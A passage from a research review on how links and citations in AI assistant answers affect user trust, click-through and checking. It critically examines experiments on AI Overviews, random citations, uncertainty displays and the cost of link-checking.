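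cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley's main example was reading web addresses to spot phishing sites. He used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell for phishing each year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours recovering, which averages 2.22 minutes a year across all users. Reading addresses for a minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long, even if it prevents every attack. The financial losses didn't justify the advice either, because Herley put annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents per internet user, and banks generally refunded their customers.

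These numbers are old, and the ten hours was an assumption, but the rule can be applied to a single link from an assistant. Suppose that following a harmful link costs $500 and that a check always catches it. Herley valued people's time at $14.50 an hour, twice the US minimum wage, so a check that takes about a minute costs $0.25. Checking pays when

chance that the link is harmful × $500 > $0.25

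| Harmful links | Expected loss from not checking | Does a $0.25 check pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.50 | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | $0.25 | Breaks even |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.05 | No |

Netcraft found a rate of 0.28% for login questions, which gives an expected loss of $1.40, enough to justify nearly six minutes of checking. But this assumes that everyone who opens a malicious link loses $500. If nine in ten notice something wrong and leave, the expected loss falls to $0.14 and the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile.

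Checks also miss some harmful links. If a check catches only half of them and 1 link in 1,000 is harmful, it saves an average of $0.25, which is exactly what it costs. But a check can take much less than a minute. The best address checks that Lain and colleagues tested took at most ten seconds and roughly halved the success of phishing. At Herley's hourly rate, ten seconds costs about four cents, so a check that good would save more than it costs if more than roughly 1 link in 6,000 were harmful.

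Users can save more time by checking a site only when they are about to enter a card number or password. Opening a shop's page is usually harmless compared with entering a card number on it, so someone who browses ten shops and buys from one can wait until the checkout and check only that one. This takes far less effort than checking every link, and it still covers the moment when the $500 is at risk.

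### Hidden rates and other people's losses

Users don't know the rate of harmful links, which they need to calculate the break-even point's relevance to them. Opening 500 of an assistant's links without trouble is weak evidence about which side of that point they are on, though they may feel entitled to stop checking. If 1 link in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 61% chance of opening 500 without meeting a harmful one. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 95%, so a clean record is likely in both cases.

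Herley thought that users often judged everyday risks better than the experts who warned them, because experts concentrated on the worst case. He also acknowledged that nobody had good data on how often most attacks succeeded. That lack of data weakens both a particular piece of advice and the claim that ignoring it is reasonable. For an assistant's users, the risk can also change without any visible sign, such as when the company changes its search system or a scammer registers an address that used to lead nowhere.

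The person who decides whether to check may also bear only part of the loss. A bank that refunds a customer takes on the customer's loss, and when a developer publishes a project with malicious code in it, the people who reuse the code may be harmed. An employee who enters a work password on a fake page might lose an afternoon, while the employer loses $50,000. With a loss that large, a one-minute check is worthwhile for the employer even if only 1 link in 200,000 is harmful, but an employee with a meeting in three minutes may skip it.

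Herley's figures partly allow for this, since he calculated the 33 cents by assuming that users bore the whole direct loss from phishing. But his $60 million left out indirect costs such as support calls, which he noted could be larger for a bank than the thefts. He added that users should not read the paper as encouragement to ignore security policies. He objected to people who give advice as though other people's time had no value.

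An employer or an assistant's maker could save users time by checking links automatically, but false alarms then become the main problem. Luo and colleagues built a filter that dealt with about 83% of high-risk responses in their test, but it also labelled 34% of harmless addresses as malicious. If 3 of 1,000 links were harmful, a filter with that false-alarm rate would flag about 340 harmless links and at most 3 harmful ones.

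## Links as a reason to trust an answer

An employee who is told that a certificate has expired may find the claim more believable because there is a link beneath it, even if they don't open the link. Two experiments tested this by adding links to AI answers, making some of the links useless, and asking people how much they trusted the answers.

### The same text with and without links

In the larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers had typed nine questions into Google and saved the AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries with source links that Google places above some search results. Five questions came from policy debates, such as whether gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were ordinary searches about inflation, jobs replaced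 by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change. Each participant read all nine answers in random order.

Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups. One group saw the answers as plain text and learned that AI had written them. Another saw the same answers in the box that Google uses to highlight an ordinary search result, and the researchers told this group that AI had not written them. The other four groups saw the AI answers with one addition each: clickable links, colours showing how well supported each statement was, a score for how many users had found such answers helpful, or an introduction explaining how AI search works. The wording was the same for every group, so it can't explain any difference between them.

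After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating, so that a higher number meant less bias, and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Someone who gave 5 for accurate, believable and trustworthy, 4 for complete and 3 for biased (reversed to 5) would have a trust score of 4.8. Participants also rated their willingness to share the answer with a friend interested in the topic, but this measures only a stated intention, since nobody sent anything.

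| Compared with the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Colours for uncertainty | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Approval score, high or low | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |

Links raised trust slightly, by 0.09, or about 0.07 standard deviations. The increase would be the same size if every participant raised one of the five ratings by one point on slightly fewer than half of the answers.

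However, the correctness of an answer can have an equally small effect on trust. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 Americans one chatbot answer each. Some of the answers contained serious errors, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or to start a blood pressure drug at five times the proper dose. Before participants learned which answers were right, they trusted the correct ones only 0.08 standard deviations more than the incorrect ones. The experiments used different scales, but when people can't easily tell whether an answer is correct, a few links may affect their trust about as much as its correctness does.

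Li and Aral's main analysis makes the effect of links look more certain than it is, because it treats nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, repeatedly shuffling participants between the groups at random to see how often chance alone would produce an effect of links on trust as large as the one they observed. It did so in 3% of the shuffles. The effect is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

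### Valid and invalid links

Participants in the link group saw some answers with only valid links and others in which the researchers had replaced one link with a bad one. In five of the seven altered answers, the replacement link was broken. In the other two, it opened a page unrelated to the answer. Li and Aral also call some of these links hallucinated, meaning invented by the AI. An invented address usually behaves like a broken link because no page exists there.

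Li and Aral found that trust was only 0.02 points lower with a broken or irrelevant link than with valid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Willingness to share hardly changed either. Neither kind of bad link had a detectable effect when they analysed the two separately.

This is good evidence that a bad link reduces trust in an answer only slightly, but it doesn't show that bad links raise trust as much as good ones. Given the margin of error, a bad link could remove up to about half of the extra trust that links bring. The researchers also changed only one link per answer, so a participant who opened a different one could have found a good source. Participants might have trusted an answer less if every link in it had been broken.

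Li and Aral left two answers out of this comparison because Google's own text already misrepresented its sources. One, about inflation, wrongly suggested higher government spending and lower taxes, which are ways to fight deflation, and linked to an article about fighting deflation. Inflation was still one of three topics on which links significantly raised trust, even though opening a link could have revealed the mistake.

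The effect of links was not significant on the other six topics, but that says little about those topics. With about 800 people in each group, an effect as small as 0.09 would reach significance on only about three topics in nine even if it were the same on all of them. (A separate test suggested that the effect on trust did vary between topics, though the effect on sharing did not.)

Li and Aral also tested whether a bad link in the first answer lowered trust in later ones. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they read, so a bad link there was the most likely to be noticed and to make them suspicious. Participants who saw one there gave that answer about the same trust score as others did, and their average across all nine answers was only 0.02 points lower, well within chance. This doesn't show that people forgive a bad link they have found, because Li and Aral didn't record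 who found one.

Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in the technology industry. In their conclusion, Li and Aral say the same of people with less experience of AI, but their results show no significant difference by how often people used AI.

### Ordinary search, scores and colours

Participants trusted the text slightly less, by 0.04 points, when they believed that AI had written it, but a gap that large arose by chance 27% of the time in the shuffling test. They were also less willing to share AI answers, and the evidence for this is better, since that gap arose by chance only about 2% of the time. The two versions differed in appearance as well as in label, and neither had links, as real search results do. The experiment therefore can't establish whether people trust Google's ordinary results more than its AI Overviews.

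The approval scores were random numbers, but they had a larger effect than the links. Participants read that a certain percentage of users had found AI answers on the topic helpful. The percentage was between 65 and 95 for some answers and between 5 and 35 for others. Trust was 0.21 points lower with a low score than with a high one, and willingness to share was 0.29 points lower. The table shows almost no effect because it combines high and low scores. If participants saw high and low scores equally often, a high score raised trust by about 0.12 points and a low score reduced it by about 0.09. Participants had no way of knowing that the scores were made up, so it was reasonable to take them seriously.

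In Li and Aral's experiment, green marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content elsewhere, and orange marked those for which it had supposedly found conflicting content or none. Some answers had both colours and some had only orange. Li and Aral conclude that colouring lowers trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but their experiment doesn't support the claim about high confidence because no answer had only green.

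Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange marks, which flag doubtful statements, than when it had both colours. If participants saw the two versions equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, while both colours left it almost unchanged. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from marking statements as doubtful.

### Clicks and time

Li and Aral report that people who trusted AI answers more also clicked more and spent less time on them. They suggest that trust may lead people to click with less critical thought. If so, a link that raises trust would also make people more likely to follow it carelessly.

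However, their click count includes every click on the page, so it doesn't show who followed a link. Most clicks were probably answers to the six rating questions on the same page, and changing an answer would have added another click, just as opening a source would. Four-fifths of the ratings in this analysis came from people who saw no source links.

The differences were also tiny. Each additional point of trust was associated with 0.11 more clicks on pages where people clicked about eight times, and with 1.1 fewer seconds on pages that took about 50 seconds. Trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in either measure. Because participants chose their own ratings, the connection could also have another cause. For example, people who already knew a topic well might have read the answer quickly and trusted it because it matched what they knew.

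The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. People who saw links made 0.33 more clicks per page than people who saw the plain AI answer, and spent six seconds longer. Some of them presumably opened a link or at least looked at one. But the groups without links differed from one another by up to 0.57 clicks, so the 0.33 difference is a poor measure of how many links people opened.

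### Relevant and random citations

Li and Aral chose the questions themselves, and some participants may not have cared about gun control or taxes. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants each typed ten questions of their own choice into a website, which sent the questions to ChatGPT and returned answers of up to three sentences. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

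The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. Some participants received relevant citations, which the website found by searching Google for the text of the answer after ChatGPT had written it, so these were not ChatGPT's sources. Others received random citations from earlier participants' questions, which could be unrelated to the answer.

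Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation produced most of the increase. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but random citations raised it by 0.27 points less.

Ding and colleagues say that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Subtracting 0.27 from 0.39 leaves an advantage of about 0.13 points for random citations over none, which could easily be chance. They tested this difference directly only for answers whose citations participants had checked, and found no significant advantage. Like Li and Aral's main analysis, theirs treats several ratings from one person as independent, but they report no stricter test.

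It is also unclear whether the randomness of the citations lowered trust. A random citation looked the same as a relevant one until someone held the mouse over it, and participants did this for fewer than one in ten of the answers with citations. To lower the average rating by 0.27 points, the people who saw a random address would have had to lower their ratings by nearly three points. But they rated those answers 7.55 on average, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Only 87 participants received random citations, so they may have been a little less trusting to begin with.

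### Why people who checked trusted less

Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, which Ding and colleagues describe as a "significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations". This doesn't show that checking caused the distrust, because participants decided for themselves whether to check, and those who did may already have had doubts.

Suppose two employees ask an assistant about the same error. One finds the answer convincing and carries on. The other remembers renewing the certificate last month, looks at the source and gives the answer a low rating. The second employee checked more and trusted the answer less, but remembering the renewal could explain both. Looking at the source might even have raised that employee's trust a little, without bringing the rating up to the first employee's.

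This is close to what Ding and colleagues predicted. They drew on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them, as when a customer leaves a car with a mechanic and doesn't watch the repair. On this view, checking is a sign of low trust and may not be its cause.

Two other findings fit that explanation. Ding and colleagues expected people who had checked a random citation to trust later answers less, but found no significant change. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked the websites that 199 people visited while answering questions with a chatbot's help. Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, and less on the particular answer. Some people may still have lost trust after seeing an irrelevant address. To measure that effect, researchers would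 have to choose at random who opens the citations.

Ding and colleagues also counted participants as checking a citation if they merely moved the mouse over it, which some may have done by accident. More than half of the people with five citations did this at least once, compared with a quarter of those with one, but it is also easier to hover over a citation accidentally when there are five. In another experiment, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) found that more visible sources led to much more hovering, but clicks remained infrequent. Someone who only hovers over a link sees the source's address without comparing the answer with the source.

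### Studies with weaker or no effects

Warren and colleagues added source icons to some chatbot answers and found no significant increase in trust compared with answers without icons. However, roughly 500 people saw each version and each gave a single rating, so the study would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found.

*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which 66 people with liberal or conservative views rated answers to political questions. Citations made no significant difference to trust, but participants put more trust in answers that didn't challenge their beliefs. A source may do little to increase trust among people who have already made up their minds about abortion or gun laws. If so, links might matter more for technical questions, where users often have no opinion to defend,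 but neither Li and Aral nor Ding and colleagues tested advice about a computer.

Any effect of sources may also disappear once people learn whether the answer was correct. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, the differences between the versions were no longer significant, and trust depended mainly on correctness. Users who don't get this feedback may have only their first impression to go on.

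### How an unopened link can build trust

One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". A link is reasonable evidence of research when a person provides it, because finding a source takes effort and a false one can be embarrassing. It is weaker evidence when it comes from an assistant, which can add a link instantly whether or not it used the page.

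A newspaper article's sources can deserve some trust even from a reader who doesn't open them, because other readers may open them and complain if they are wrong. An assistant often writes an answer for one person, so if that person doesn't open the links, probably nobody will.

Links are also too common to help users much in telling good answers from bad ones, unless they look at the linked sources. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found references in 92% of Google's AI answers to searches that were not about Covid.

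Users also favoured answers with more citations when they voted between competing AI answers in *Search Arena* (2025), and irrelevant citations counted almost as much in an answer's favour as ones that supported its claims. The comparisons were not randomised, so answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. In *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, users were more discriminating and preferred citations that were relevant and correctly matched to the text. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), readers were also less likely to choose an answer when its in-text citations didn't match its reference list, a fault they could see without opening a link.

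Li and Aral's experiment and, less firmly, Ding and colleagues' suggest that people can take a link as a sign of quality without opening it. Links can still be useful, since Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) found that sources can make people less likely to accept wrong answers. But an assistant's maker could raise trust by adding links, even if the answers became no more accurate.

This extra trust may not change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports an experiment in which a tool that traced an AI's claims to their evidence lowered people's trust in language models but didn't change how much they relied on them.

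Neither Li and Aral nor Ding and colleagues measured harm from following a link. Li and Aral's bad links were broken or irrelevant, and Ding and colleagues' random citations were search results for other people's questions. No participant had to decide whether to enter a password, install a program or pay a shop, so the experiments can't show whether people who trust an answer because of its links are also more likely to follow instructions on a dangerous page.

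## Whether users open the links and check

A link can make an answer more convincing to someone who never opens it, and people very rarely open the links in Google's AI Overviews. For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the ordinary browsing of 900 American adults for a month. When a search page had an AI Overview, participants opened one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits.

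### A month of browsing

The 900 adults belonged to a survey panel that recruits by postal address so that its members resemble the population. They agreed to install software that recorded the URL and time of each web page they visited. In March 2025, they visited 2.46 million pages, including 91,121 Google search pages.

The records contained web addresses but not what was on the screen. To find out which searches had produced an Overview, the researchers ran all 68,879 different searches again in April and saved the results. About 18% produced one. Some people may have seen an Overview in March that had gone by April, or the reverse. Random errors of this kind would make pages with and without Overviews look more alike than they were.

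The researchers then looked at what each person did next.

| Next action | Pages with an Overview | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Opened an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched again or went to a site not in the results | About 65% | About 69% |

(The last row is what remains after subtracting the others.)

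Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, defines the categories behind these figures. Pew counted a session as "ended" if the person left the browser for five seconds or more, perhaps to answer a text message. It counted people as having "opened a source" only if the next page they visited was one of the first three the Overview cited. Someone who searched again in different words to see whether other pages agreed with the Overview had checked it, but appears in the last row. The 1% is therefore a fair estimate of how often people went straight to a cited source, but it underestimates how often they checked.

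Chapekis and colleagues also tested whether the differences came from the kinds of searches that produce Overviews. Google shows Overviews more often for long searches and questions, and people may behave differently after such searches anyway. Their statistical model accounted for a search's length in words, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. It also included a separate baseline for each person, so that a few people who hardly ever click could not distort the result.

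After these adjustments, the odds of opening a result were still about half as high with an Overview, and the odds of ending the session were about 1.6 times as high. For searches that began with a question word, the odds of ending the session were only about 1.2 times as high. People often ended the session after asking a question even without an Overview, so part of the gap between 26% and 16% reflects what people were searching for.

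The model still can't show that Overviews caused people to stop, and Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that they did. The model accounts for the form of a search but not for what the person wanted. "How many ounces are in a pound" and "why does my chest hurt" are both questions, but a number is a complete answer only to the first. If Google shows Overviews mainly when a short answer is enough, people would leave those pages sooner no matter who wrote the answer.

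### Hiding the Overviews

To find out whether Overviews change how people search, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, removed them at random. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For some participants the extension left Google alone. For others it deleted each Overview as the page loaded and moved the remaining results up to fill the gap, and participants generally didn't realise that this was happening. (A third group went to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them dropped out or got round the extension that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.)

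When Google offered an Overview, people who saw it opened an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, about 38% fewer than the 0.61 opened by people for whom the extension hid it. The two groups behaved alike on searches for which Google offered no Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction slightly higher, at 39.8%, and report that links inside Overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

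These rates are much higher than Pew's, partly because Agarwal and Sen counted every result a person opened, while Pew recorded only the next action. Agarwal and Sen also recruited only people who browsed actively on a computer.

The fall in clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 doesn't necessarily mean that users check less. People who see no Overview open a website to find an answer and have nothing from an AI to check, whereas people who see one may open the same website to compare the two. The fall therefore includes both people who no longer had to look for an answer and people who would otherwise have read more widely, and click data alone can't separate these groups.

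### Checking somewhere else

Counting clicks on an assistant's own links can also miss nearly all the checking people do. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions each and used a browser extension to record the websites they visited. The page already showed a chatbot's answer to each question, with working links to its sources. Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could also click a button beside the answer to open a Google search, or use any other source.

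Users opened at least one non-AI website for about 55% of the answers, but only 1% of the pages they opened (roughly 20 of 2,000) came from the chatbot's links. A researcher who counted only clicks on those links would have concluded that almost nobody checked.

The 55% figure is not a guide to everyday behavior, because the search button invited people to check, participants earned a little more for correct answers, and most people who began the survey left when asked to install the extension. Those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious or just unusually willing to be tracked. The experiment is more useful for showing where people look when they have doubts. Participants hardly ever looked at the source the chatbot offered.

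It also shows that checking was largely a habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a non-AI website for every question, 63 never did, and 54 did so for some questions. Yet when asked afterwards, 115 described checking selectively, for example when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked selectively in other ways, such as by asking a second chatbot. But whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people looked elsewhere.

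People who distrusted chatbots checked more, but Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after the task. Half the answers were wrong, so participants who checked had more chances to notice errors and lose trust in chatbots.

People who could search the web were still influenced by the chatbot. The odds that a participant answered correctly were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, and people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. These results may understate how much searching usually helps, because the questions were unusually hard to check. The researchers had deliberately used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but the chatbot's wrong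 answer was Asian elephants, whose test came in 2006 and is better known. Someone who searched could easily find pages that repeated the mistake.

One of the answers the researchers counted as wrong was arguable. The question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot's wrong version gave 2000, the year Estonia established a legal basis for access, while the researchers' answer was 2009, when France recognised it as a basic right. Participants did worst on this question, though some of those marked wrong may have read their sources carefully.

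Yazan and colleagues suggest that people could check one AI with another, though their data only weakly support this. Participants who used other AI tools more often were more accurate overall, but the same person was no more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more. The more frequent users may simply have been better at finding answers.

The chatbot's tone was warm for half the participants, with emojis and an opening "Amazing question!", and neutral for the others. The warm tone did not change how often people looked elsewhere to check its answers, but it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with a wrong one.

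### Showing people where to look

If people check answers out of habit, an assistant might help by pointing to the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of doing this in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. Their 192 participants, most of whom had a degree and none of whom worked in medicine, each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini had written an answer to each in advance, and four of those answers were wrong. Participants could open the sources listed below the answer or use a Google search panel beside it, and the software logged both.

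The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays. The baseline showed only the answer and its sources. The second display added a bar with one figure for the whole answer. For example, when the model gave the wrong order for two approvals of the drug dupilumab, the bar showed 87% uncertainty. (On a yes-or-no question, anyone who took that figure literally should have chosen the opposite answer.)

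The third display broke the answer into a claim and the arguments for and against it, and drew them as a diagram with a percentage on each. For the employee's locked folder, the diagram might put "your certificate has expired" in the centre and connect it to "certificates last a year", which supports the claim, and "the folder opened yesterday", which counts against it. Villavicencio and colleagues call this relation-level uncertainty. The fourth display shaded individual words, using darker red for greater uncertainty. In "your certificate expired on 3 March", the date might be dark red and the rest pale.

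With the diagram, people checked wrong answers more often than right ones. They opened links on 20.4% of wrong answers and 11.8% of right ones, and searched the web for 33.9% of wrong answers and 15.7% of right ones. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind with the baseline or the shaded words. With the single figure, participants reported searching the web for 51.2% of wrong answers and 39.7% of right ones.

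But the diagram also reduced checking overall. The paper gives the chance of clicking a link as 0.318 with the diagram and 0.557 at baseline. These figures are more likely to be average numbers of clicks, about 32 per 100 questions with the diagram and 56 without it. As a probability, 0.318 doesn't fit the other results, since 20.4% and 11.8% average only about 16%. One margin of error in its table of clicks also extends above 100%, which is impossible for a share of questions.

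The click rates in the table weaken the case for the diagram. Baseline participants clicked about 67 times per 100 wrong answers and 48 times per 100 right ones. With the diagram, the rates were 37 and 20. The gap between wrong and right answers was slightly larger at baseline, but it was not statistically significant because clicking varied so much among those participants. Villavicencio and colleagues report that the effect of a wrong answer on link use differed between displays, but they don't say which displays differed. The diagram may have helped people choose what to check, or it may mostly have reduced clicking on everything.

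The checking did not lead to better answers. Baseline participants clicked far more, but they accepted 51.7% of wrong answers, against 51.9% for people with the diagram. Overall accuracy was also almost the same, at 65.7% at baseline and 64.6% with the diagram. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, against 67.4% at baseline), but did not make them more accurate, because half the answers were wrong. In another experiment, orange marks on doubtful statements lowered people's trust ratings, so a display that makes an answer look less certain can reduce trust without reducing agreement.

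Some participants found that links were broken or irrelevant, and others may not have understood what they read. One of the model's answers included the false claim that US regulators had approved the drug spironolactone for acne, although its sources included a page titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label use means prescribing a drug for something regulators have not approved it for. Anyone who knew the term could have caught the mistake from the title alone, while someone who didn't could have missed it even after opening the page. One participant who was very confident and reported checking carefully through web searches got half the questions right, no better than guessing.

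### When search results repeat the mistake

Checking also depends on what the other sources contain. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave 261 people one health question each, such as whether traction (a stretching treatment) helps lower back pain. One group had ordinary search results. Another had the same kind of results below an AI Overview, which the researchers set up to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked the question directly. The third group had the misleading Overview and a copilot chatbot that coached them in judging sources but would not answer the question.

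| | Ordinary results | Overview | Overview and copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The wrong Overview clearly misled people. This is stronger evidence of over-reliance than any record of clicks, because the researchers knew the Overview was wrong and assigned it at random. Some people accepted its answer without opening any links, but a wrong answer at the top of the page can also affect how people read the results below it.

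The copilot is harder to judge. People who used it opened the fewest results, yet they answered correctly nine percentage points more often than people who had only the Overview, though that difference could easily be chance. Bink and colleagues suggest that the copilot may have protected people from the wrong answer, since their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people with ordinary results. However, it was almost 14 percentage points lower, a difference that would have been significant without the stricter threshold the researchers used to allow for testing several hypotheses.

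Most people in the copilot group used it before they searched. Their conversations lasted three minutes on average, in a study that the researchers expected to take seven, and some people may not have wanted to read websites after that. The copilot responded to questions with more questions, and several people wanted a straight answer. One told it, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Another said afterwards that it had made them think rather than search without thinking.

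Across all three groups, 62% of those who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Opening results may not have caused the difference, because people chose whether to open them, and those who did so most were shown ordinary results, with no wrong Overview to mislead them.

Another reason for caution is that the short extracts on the search page were about twice as likely to say only that a treatment worked as to say only that it didn't. First clicks were even more one-sided, with 56% going to results that said the treatment worked and 1.8% to results that said it didn't. But the correct answer was no for two of the three treatments. Only 32.6% of people answered correctly about traction and 41.7% about antioxidants for female infertility, compared with 89.4% about melatonin for jet lag, which does work.

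The search results were therefore likely to expose the Overview's mistake only for melatonin, where the Overview wrongly said no and most websites probably said yes. For traction and antioxidants, a person who doubted the Overview and opened the first promising result would probably have found the same wrong answer and felt more confident in it.

### Satisfied users or over-reliance

Most Google searches end without a visit to another site anyway, so a 1% click rate doesn't prove that people believe whatever an Overview tells them. The UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of American searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes has no reason to open a link once the time is on the screen.

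The survey at the end of Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives this explanation some support. People who saw Overviews opened fewer websites but were about as satisfied with their searches as people who didn't see them, so they don't seem to have missed the pages they skipped. They weren't noticeably more satisfied either, which weakens the idea that Overviews reduce clicks by serving people better. The survey questions were also about searching in general, so one bad answer in two weeks would hardly have affected the results, and people can be satisfied with a wrong answer if they don't know it's wrong.

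Satisfaction is a good reason not to check only if the answers are also reliable. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and compared 98,020 claims from the Overviews with the pages they cited. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and a further 7.0% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve. If the claims came from all the Overviews collected, each Overview had about 13 claims, and there was about one conflicting claim for every two Overviews.

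That doesn't mean half of all Overviews are harmful, because errors may cluster in a few bad ones, many are probably trivial, and a claim that is missing from its source can still be true. But readers can't avoid the problem by trusting a citation to a respectable hospital, because Xu and colleagues found little connection between the quality of the sources and how faithfully the Overview represented them. If people open cited sources on 1% of visits, they will miss nearly all these discrepancies unless they are very good at choosing when to click.

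Which answers a user checks can matter more than how many they check. Suppose someone reads 100 Overviews, five of which concern medicines or money, and one of those five contains a mistake that would cost $500. A person who opens the sources for 20 of the 100 at random has a 20% chance of checking the answer with that mistake, while a person who opens them only for the five important answers is certain to check it. If both can recognise a mistake when they see one, the second person is much safer despite checking a quarter as many answers.

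Users can tell which answers are important more easily than which are wrong. Yazan and colleagues' participants could not use importance to decide what to check, because all six questions were trivia worth the same small payment. People who never checked a fact about elephants might still check the dose of a drug.

Low click rates are compatible with both explanations. Pew's browsing records don't show whether the Overviews were correct or what people did with the information. Bink and colleagues show that people over-rely on Overviews that are wrong, but they put the errors there on purpose, so their experiment can't show how often people are misled in ordinary use. To estimate that, researchers would need to follow people through their usual searches, establish which answers were right, and record whether people looked elsewhere and what they did next.

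### Links that ask for action

All these studies concern links to information, and a person who ignores such a link may already have what they need. When the link is to a crisis line or a page for reporting a stolen card, opening it is the first step of what the assistant is recommending, and someone who ignores a crisis line may still be in danger.

Even so, a low click-through rate for a crisis line would be hard to interpret. Suppose a cautious chatbot shows a crisis-line link to 1,000 people, 50 of whom are in crisis. If 20 people open the link, the click-through rate is 2%. Those 20 could all be in crisis, which would mean that 40% of the people in crisis opened it, or they could all be people who were curious or worried about a friend. Some people in crisis might also have dialled the number shown in the message, which a click log would not record, while others might have opened the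 page and never called.

Clicks are a poor measure of success for support pages too. A customer who opens a page about stolen cards still has to block the card, while one who rings the bank instead may never click the link. A bank could learn more by measuring how many customers blocked their stolen cards after its assistant offered the link, and how quickly they did it.

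## Explanations, confidence and tone

A user who doesn't open an assistant's links has to judge its message by what is on the screen. An assistant that tells an employee an expired certificate caused an error might say only that, or add a paragraph of reasons. It might write "I'm certain" or "it may be", and it might sound like a manual or a friendly colleague. Any of these choices could make the employee more likely to renew the certificate, but they help the employee only if they have a stronger effect when the certificate has expired than when it hasn't.

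### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2024 study in which 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Each person answered three questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. They could ask ChatGPT unlimited follow-up questions but could not search the web. They then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong.

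In the first round, participants ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident in the nine wrong answers (6.15 out of 7) as in the 33 correct ones (5.97). The prompts hardly helped. In 47 second attempts with the same assistant, participants changed their answer only three times, but their confidence rose 19 times.

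Kim and colleagues found three features that seemed to affect whether people relied on an answer. Explanations made answers more convincing, and one participant said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. Contradictions made answers less convincing. A participant comparing the dates of Tesla's first car and Dropbox's founding noticed that ChatGPT had given both 2008 and 2006 for the car, questioned it further and reached the right answer. Sources also helped some people. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source.

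The study had 16 participants, so these counts are useful only for deciding what to test. A researcher was also watching, which may be why participants opened sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided them, compared with 26% in the later online experiment.

### Explanations and sources in 308 people's answers

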